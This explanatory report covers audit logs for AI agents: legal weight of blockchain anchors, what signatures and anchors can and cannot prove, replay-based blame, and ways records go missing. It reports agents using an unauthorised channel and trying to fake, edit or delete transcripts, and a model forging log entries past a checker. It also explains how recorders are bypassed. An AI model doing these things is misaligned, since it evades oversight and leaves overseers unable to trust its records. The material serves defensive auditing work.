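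The EU revised its eIDAS regulation, which covers electronic identification and trust services, in 2024. Article 45k now bars courts from rejecting an electronic ledger as evidence solely because it is electronic or isn't a "qualified" ledger. A court therefore can't reject Company A's anchor on Ethereum for either reason alone. If a ledger is qualified, courts also presume that its records are intact and in the correct order.

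Article 45l sets four conditions for a qualified ledger. One or more qualified trust service providers, which are officially supervised companies, must create and manage it. The ledger must also establish where its records came from, keep them in a unique chronological order, and make any later change immediately detectable. Bitcoin and Ethereum fail the first condition because anyone can help run them. A federated ledger run by company A, its bank and its suppliers would also fail, unless qualified providers managed it.

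For most companies, a qualified timestamp is probably the simpler choice. Under Article 41 of the same regulation, courts presume that the timestamp's date and time are accurate and that the data bound to it is intact. If company A sends each root to a qualified timestamp authority, it gets this presumption throughout the EU without joining a ledger. The presumption for qualified ledgers covers the order of records but not the exact time of each one.

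Chinese courts have dealt with blockchain evidence since at least June 2018, when the Hangzhou Internet Court accepted it in a copyright case between the companies Huatai Yimei and Daotong. An outside service had captured the disputed web page and put hashes of the capture on the Factom and Bitcoin blockchains. As well as the blockchain records, the court examined whether the service was independent, how it had captured the page, and whether the hashes matched.

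The Supreme People's Court's rules on online litigation, in force since August 2021, draw the same distinction. If data stored on a blockchain passes a technical check, a court may find that nobody altered it after it was stored, unless sufficient evidence shows otherwise. If the other side gives reasons to doubt that the data was genuine before it was stored, the court must examine the matter. It can ask the party that submitted the data for proof, and consider how the data arose, who witnessed it and whether other evidence supports it.

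A statute on blockchain records in the US state of Vermont has a similar limit. A record is admissible without a witness to authenticate it if a qualified person declares under oath when the record entered the blockchain and that keeping such records was a regular practice. The court then presumes that the record is authentic and its date of entry is correct, but the statute excludes any presumption that the contents are true.

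These rules would help company A prove that its approval record hasn't changed since 10:05. They wouldn't help if company B argued that the recorder wrote a false approval at 10:04. On that point, the finance manager's signature or testimony would persuade a court more than any number of validators.

Erasing records can also cause a company to lose its case, because a court can admit the remaining hash but cannot tell from it who approved the payment. As soon as a dispute looks likely, the company should suspend deletion of the relevant records and write down why. The GDPR's exception for legal claims allows this, but only for data that the claim requires.

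## What an auditor can and cannot conclude from the log

A year after the 4,200-euro payment, company B complains that the money never arrived. Company A replies that its agent paid the invoice in full, with the finance manager's approval, and gives record 61 to an auditor as proof.

Before anyone opens the record, the companies should agree on what it has to prove. Zhao asks them to specify four things: the policy and its version, the actions and period in question, the records required and who writes them, and the rule for reaching a verdict. "Our agent is safe" is inadequate because it specifies none of these. Here the claims could be that the agent paid company B 4,200 euros on a certain day, and that one person had approved the payment, as company A's rule required. The auditor can find each claim supported, contradicted or undecidable, and for an undecidable claim names the record that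 would have settled it.

### One payment, step by step

| What the auditor does | What a match establishes |
|---|---|
| Obtains record 61, the payment order, its salt, the seven helper hashes and the previous root | Company A has these files today |
| Hashes the salt and payment order, and compares the result with the hash in the record | The record refers to this payment order |
| Checks the signature with a public key that did not come from company A's file | Somebody with the gateway's key signed the record, at an unknown time |
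| Combines the record's hash with the helper hashes and the previous root | The record belongs to the batch with this root |
| Finds that root on the ledger, under the account that company A named before the dispute | The record has existed in this form since 10:05 on the day of the payment |
| Checks that the neighbouring anchors link up and that no other root exists for the batch | No whole batch is missing, and the account published only one version |
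| Compares the record with company B's books and the bank's statement | Whether the money left, and where it went |

Until the auditor finds the root on the ledger, the matches don't rule out a forgery. Company A could have written the payment order this morning, signed it and built a new tree around it. Finding the root anchored on the ledger at 10:05 rules out any forgery made after that time.

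Suppose every check succeeds, but company B's books show no payment. That alone doesn't prove the money never arrived, because company B would gain by denying receipt. The bank's statement shows that 4,200 euros left company A's account at 10:03 for an account that company B doesn't own, and the payment order contains the same account number. A forged invoice had misled the agent. Record 61 is accurate and its proof is valid, but company B never received the money.

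### What a valid proof leaves open

People often take a valid proof to settle more than it does.

| Claim about the log | Does a valid proof settle it? | How the claim could still be false |
|---|---|---|
| Record 61 is unchanged since 10:05 | Yes, while the hash function is secure | |
| It existed by 10:05 | Yes, if nobody has rewritten the ledger | |
| The gateway's key signed it | Yes, though a thief may have had the key | |
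| It is true | No | The bank refused the transfer, but the gateway recorded a success |
| The log is complete | No | The agent also paid another supplier 1,900 euros without leaving a record |
| Somebody authorised the payment | No | The agent wrote the approval itself |
| The approval caused the payment | No | The agent would have paid without it |

The counterexamples rely on an argument that Zhao formalizes. If two histories would leave the auditor with the same records, and a claim is true in only one of them, then no way of reading those records can settle the claim.

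An honest operator can still produce a false record. *NovaFabric*, the design for recording agent sessions, includes software that reruns old sessions. For each rerun, the software recorded the number of tool calls in the original session as the number of tool replies it had taken from storage. It had taken none, and the false number became part of sealed evidence. The developer has since fixed this fault, but a similar one in a count of model calls was still open in September 2026.

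In the disputed payment, the finance manager's approval was genuine, but the approval screen showed company B's name and the amount, not the account number. If company A's rule requires a person to approve only the amount, the agent followed the rule even though the money went to a fraudster. If the rule also requires approval of the account, the manager's approval doesn't cover this payment. Zhao shows that an auditor can't confirm compliance with the stricter rule unless an independent record ties the approval to the exact payment details. Even that record wouldn't show what the manager understood when approving the payment.

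A missing approval does not prove that none was given if company A has lost its authorization server's log for that hour. Zhao would then call the claim undecidable and report the lost log as a separate failing.

### Testing causes by replaying a run

The order of entries shows that the approval preceded the payment, but not that the agent would have waited for it. Sardianos, Pla and colleagues (2026), in *HANSARD*, propose an architecture for investigating harm by groups of agents. It reruns the recorded events without one of the agents and measures how much less often the harm occurs:

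effect of X = P(harm) − P(harm without X)

Suppose company A runs two purchasing agents that read the same mailbox, and the first to open the forged invoice pays it. If the investigator removes that agent from the replay, the other one pays. Each agent therefore has an effect of 0, although removing both has an effect of 1. Sardianos and colleagues warn that somebody could deliberately spread a harmful act across interchangeable agents so that none of them seems decisive. They propose a measure that exposes this:

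ρ = (effect of removing all agents − sum of the individual effects) / effect of removing all agents

For the two purchasing agents, ρ is (1 − 0 − 0) / 1 = 1, which means the combination produced the harm. If one agent read invoices and the other paid them, removing either would have prevented the payment, so ρ would be (1 − 1 − 1) / 1 = −1.

To show that the first purchasing agent was still a cause, the investigator runs the replay again without it, this time keeping the second agent inactive, as it was in the actual events. In this replay, nobody pays the invoice.

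This method needs a run that investigators can replay, which proved difficult in *NovaFabric*. Its replay mode gives the agent's software stored replies from the model but not from tools. In tests on ten recorded scenarios about software releases, no replay contacted a live model, but only two finished within five minutes because the software tried to contact the real systems and got stuck. An auditor who replayed the purchasing agent this way would first have to disconnect the machine from the bank, or the replay might pay the fraudster again.

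Even a completed replay shows only what the agent might have done, so Sardianos and colleagues propose running many replays and stating a margin of error and a threshold with each finding. If a search finds no cause, they would report how far the search went and not treat the result as proof of innocence.

### Actions that left no record

Company A also tells its customers that a person approves every payment above 1,000 euros. If the list of approvals is complete, one payment above that amount with no listed approval contradicts the claim. Supporting the claim is much harder, because the auditor has to rule out unrecorded payments.

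Zhao proves that signatures and anchors can't show that a log is complete. For any history in which a person approved every payment, there is another with one extra, unapproved payment that company A left out of its log. Every signature, hash and anchor is the same in both, so an auditor who has only these can't tell the two histories apart. Bindschaedler and colleagues list completeness as an explicit non-goal of their recorder.

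In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested a coding agent whose runtime kept a hash chain over its own log. They made the runtime leave out the model's reply in 14 runs and add an invented sentence in another 14, and the chain passed verification all 28 times. They also examined 16 agent frameworks and found none with a record that an outsider could check without trusting the runtime.

Software can also lose records when nobody is trying to hide anything. The coding agent SWE-agent, for example, accepts one tool call per turn. When a model sent several at once, SWE-agent rejected the reply and saved neither the reply nor a record of the rejection. In one set of tests, 19 of 28 runs were missing content for this or a similar reason. The rejected calls never ran, but an investigator would not learn from the log what the model had tried to do.

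*NovaFabric* had a worse gap in an early version, which recorded no network calls, file events or human approvals in any real session and gave no error. The developer noticed only after comparing the sessions with a list of the record types that each should contain. After the repair, sessions had on average 65% of the expected types. The list includes types that the software can't yet record, so this doesn't mean that 35% of events were lost.

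*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) describes its audit records as "complete by construction" because every decision produces a record. This can be true only of decisions that pass through the architecture. The paper also says that surviving records will show an auditor which others are missing, but that works only if a surviving record refers to the missing one.

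A log can also record every action and still be of little use. *Auditable Agents* (2026) measures separately whether an action appears in the log and whether enough detail survives to reconstruct it. A log that lists every payment but omits the payees would do well on the first measure and badly on the second.

Records can go missing at several points:

- **The action bypasses the recorder.** In the Hugging Face case, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board that nobody had authorised, according to an investigation by the research groups METR and Redwood Research that Brömme cites. A recorder on the approved channels would have missed them.
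- **No service issues a receipt.** An agent that edits a local file, or calls a service without receipts, leaves nothing in Sello, the receipt protocol designed by Figuera. The owner sees an empty log and can't tell whether the agent was idle.
- **The log returns only some receipts.** If company A asks for its agent's receipts and gets ten out of twenty, all ten pass every check. The log's operator may be hiding the rest, its search index may be incomplete, or the other receipts may be in a different log.
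- **The operator drops a record before closing the batch.** The Flight Recorder's chain of roots reveals a missing batch, but not a record that never entered one.

### How far the remedies go

| Remedy | Action bypasses the recorder | No service issues a receipt | Log withholds receipts | Operator drops a record before the batch closes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence numbers | No | No | Yes, if receipts have them | Only if someone else assigns them |
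| Regular heartbeat records | No | No | Only if heartbeats are missing too | Only if the recorder stops |
| Outside witnesses | No | No | No | No |
| Attested gateway | Only if it is the sole way out | Yes, for calls that pass through it | No | Yes, if the gateway numbers and signs each record |
| Several logs | No | No | Yes, unless all withhold the same receipts | No |
| Reconciliation with outside records | If the action left a trace elsewhere | If the action left a trace elsewhere | Yes, for actions with an outside record | Yes, for actions with an outside record |

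The reliability of sequence numbers depends on who assigns them. If company A's own recorder assigns them, it can drop record 61 before closing the batch and give that number to the next record. Sardianos and colleagues place independent recorders at five points: calls to the model, calls to tools, messages between agents, changes to memory, and delegation. Each recorder numbers its own entries, so a missing entry leaves a gap that is visible when the next one arrives. An operator who controls a recorder can still cheat, and only a comparison with another organisation's records would reveal it.

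Numbering the log entries cannot reveal missing actions on a channel that has no recorder. Sardianos and colleagues therefore want operators to publish a signed list of monitored and known unmonitored channels before the agents start. An investigator could then tell whether evidence is missing because nobody planned to record it or because it has disappeared.

A heartbeat is a record that a program writes at fixed times to show that it is running. If company A's recorder writes one every minute, it can still omit the payment at 10:03. Figuera suggests that selected services should send heartbeats whether or not the agent calls them, so that a missing heartbeat serves as a warning. The operator could block these too, so some would have to go straight to the agent's owner. The owner could learn more if each heartbeat included a running count of the agent's calls, because they could compare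 the bank's count with the number of receipts, but nobody has built this yet.

Outside witnesses can expose a deletion made after they received the latest hash, but they cannot detect a record that company A dropped before then.

An attested gateway gives better protection, as Bindschaedler and colleagues suggest, because an auditor can check that it isn't a version that skips records. But all of the agent's traffic must pass through the gateway. Dai and colleagues enforced this by confining each of 84 test runs to a network whose only exit was their recorder, and no attempt to connect around it succeeded. Stolen hardware keys and unmonitored side channels remain risks.

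If a log's operator withholds receipts, the owner can find them by downloading and searching the whole log. This takes a lot of bandwidth and computing but doesn't rely on the operator's answer. The operator could also sign a statement that its answer includes every match up to a certain entry. If another matching receipt from before that entry turned up later, the signed statement would prove the answer false. Sending each receipt to several logs is simpler, but none of these methods can detect that a service never wrote a receipt.

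### Comparing the log with someone else's records

Financial auditors look for missing entries by starting from an outside source, such as a bank statement, and tracing each item into the books. They also trace entries from the books back to the source to find recorded payments that never happened. An auditor of an agent's log needs to do both.

Dai and colleagues automated this method for coding agents. A separate program recorded everything that passed between the runtime and the model, the processes that ran, and the files that changed, then compared this record with the runtime's log. The researchers set the rules before the main test and altered 66 logs. The comparison detected 64 of the alterations, and its check for invented entries flagged none of 84 unaltered logs.

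An earlier test shows why the rules matter. The comparison caught 109 of 115 alterations, but it also flagged 37 of 115 unaltered logs under the exceptions the researchers had specified beforehand. Many of these false alarms came from the last tool output of a run, which never goes back to the model.

In another test, an AI model that knew the rules tried to add false entries. All 65 attempts with new text failed, but all 35 that reused a genuine sentence from the log succeeded, because the program checked only whether a sentence had occurred, not how often. A one-line change stopped all 50 attempts in the next round, but it also caused two false alarms on 21 unaltered logs from one agent.

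The runtime could also give the same false result to both the model and the log. The researchers tested this by changing failed software tests to passes before the results reached either one. The record of the model's messages contained the false results, but the separate record of processes showed the failures in all 11 cases. For company A, the equivalent would be a gateway that reports a successful payment to both the agent and the log when the bank's statement shows that the payment did not succeed.

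These results come from coding tasks of at most seven minutes, and they assume that whoever runs the second recorder is honest. Model providers can supply their own copies of the model calls, which the operator doesn't control. Dai and colleagues retrieved copies of 708 calls from one provider, and all were identical to their own. *NovaFabric* reports a similar match with a provider's records across 13 time periods in a separate deployment. Such copies show what the model proposed, but not always what the software then did.

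An auditor can compare company A's payment log with its bank statement. If the statement lists 41 payments above 1,000 euros and the log lists 40, the extra payment is either an unrecorded one by the agent or one that a person made from the same account. Zhao describes the same problem with a shared email account and calls the extra email undecidable. Company A can avoid this by giving the agent its own bank account or login. Even a perfect match with the bank statement wouldn't show whether the agent copied a customer list to its own machine, since no outsider would have a record of that.

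### Whether the logs have helped investigators

The main evidence that the Flight Recorder is useful is the search experiment with planted failures. Queries on structured fields reached a precision of 1.0 (every result was relevant), while text searches of a plain log reached 0.013 and 0.077.

The better results came from the record format, not the blockchain. Structured records scored 1.0 on all five questions about the planted attack, even without a hash chain, Merkle tree or anchor. One question was about the chain of events leading to the harm, which could not be reconstructed at all from the plain log. Bindschaedler and colleagues attribute this failure to the plain log's lack of hash links, but the events could be reconstructed from the structured log without a hash chain.

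The researchers also planted a dispute between two organisations. Every version of the log, including the plain one, contained enough information to resolve it. All anchoring added was that a neutral party could check the evidence without trusting either side. The researchers simulated the failures and ran each scenario once, so the experiment doesn't show how much time a real investigator would save.

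No widely reported audit, investigation or court case seems to have relied on an anchored agent log yet. One might have helped in the Hugging Face investigation, where METR and Redwood Research found that agents had tried to fake, edit or delete transcripts, with limited success in faking tool calls. Anchors would have exposed edits to entries that were already anchored, but not entries that were false when the agents wrote them.

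### Who checks millions of records

Help Net Security calculates that a person reading one action per minute without a break would need twelve days to read the 17,600 actions in the Hugging Face attack. A computer could verify that many Sello receipts in a few seconds, but this would show only that the receipts are genuine and unchanged.

AI models can read logs faster than people. In tests by Dai and colleagues, three models correctly named what had gone wrong in 74% to 91% of runs when they had the log, and in at most 17% when they had only the final code. AI models were much worse at judging whether a log had been altered. One recognised 49% of altered logs and wrongly suspected 5% of the originals. Another recognised 85% but suspected 42% of the originals. Panels of three people, deciding by majority, recognised 37% and suspected 10%. It is sensible to have ordinary software compare the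 log with outside records, and to have people or AI models investigate the differences.

If comparing every payment is impractical, the auditor can check a sample, but it must come from the bank's list because a sample from company A's log can't include a missing record. If a fraction *f* of the bank's payments is missing from the log, a random sample of *n* payments finds at least one of them with probability 1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*. With 1% missing, a sample of 300 has a 95% chance of finding any. If only one payment in 100,000 is missing, the chance falls to 0.3%, so sampling is a poor way to look for a single fraud.

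People who lose money when a record is wrong have the best reason to check it. Company B will look for its 4,200 euros without any reward. Agent vendors have a commercial reason to keep a checkable log. Brian Kuan, the developer of the halo-record logging software, told Help Net Security that it "closes deals". Kuan also mentions AIUC-1, a standard that requires tamper-evident logs, and insurers who have begun to ask about them. But Kuan plans to earn money from a witness service, and he says most users so far are engineers and security researchers trying the software out.

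A customer who asks for a tamper-evident log before signing a contract may never check its records. The deposit that Bindschaedler and colleagues propose would reward outsiders for checking them, but only for fraud they can prove, such as two conflicting roots for the same batch. A payment omitted from the log leaves no such proof on the ledger. An outsider would need the bank's records to claim a reward for finding one, and company A has no reason to share them unless a customer, insurer or regulator requires it from the start.
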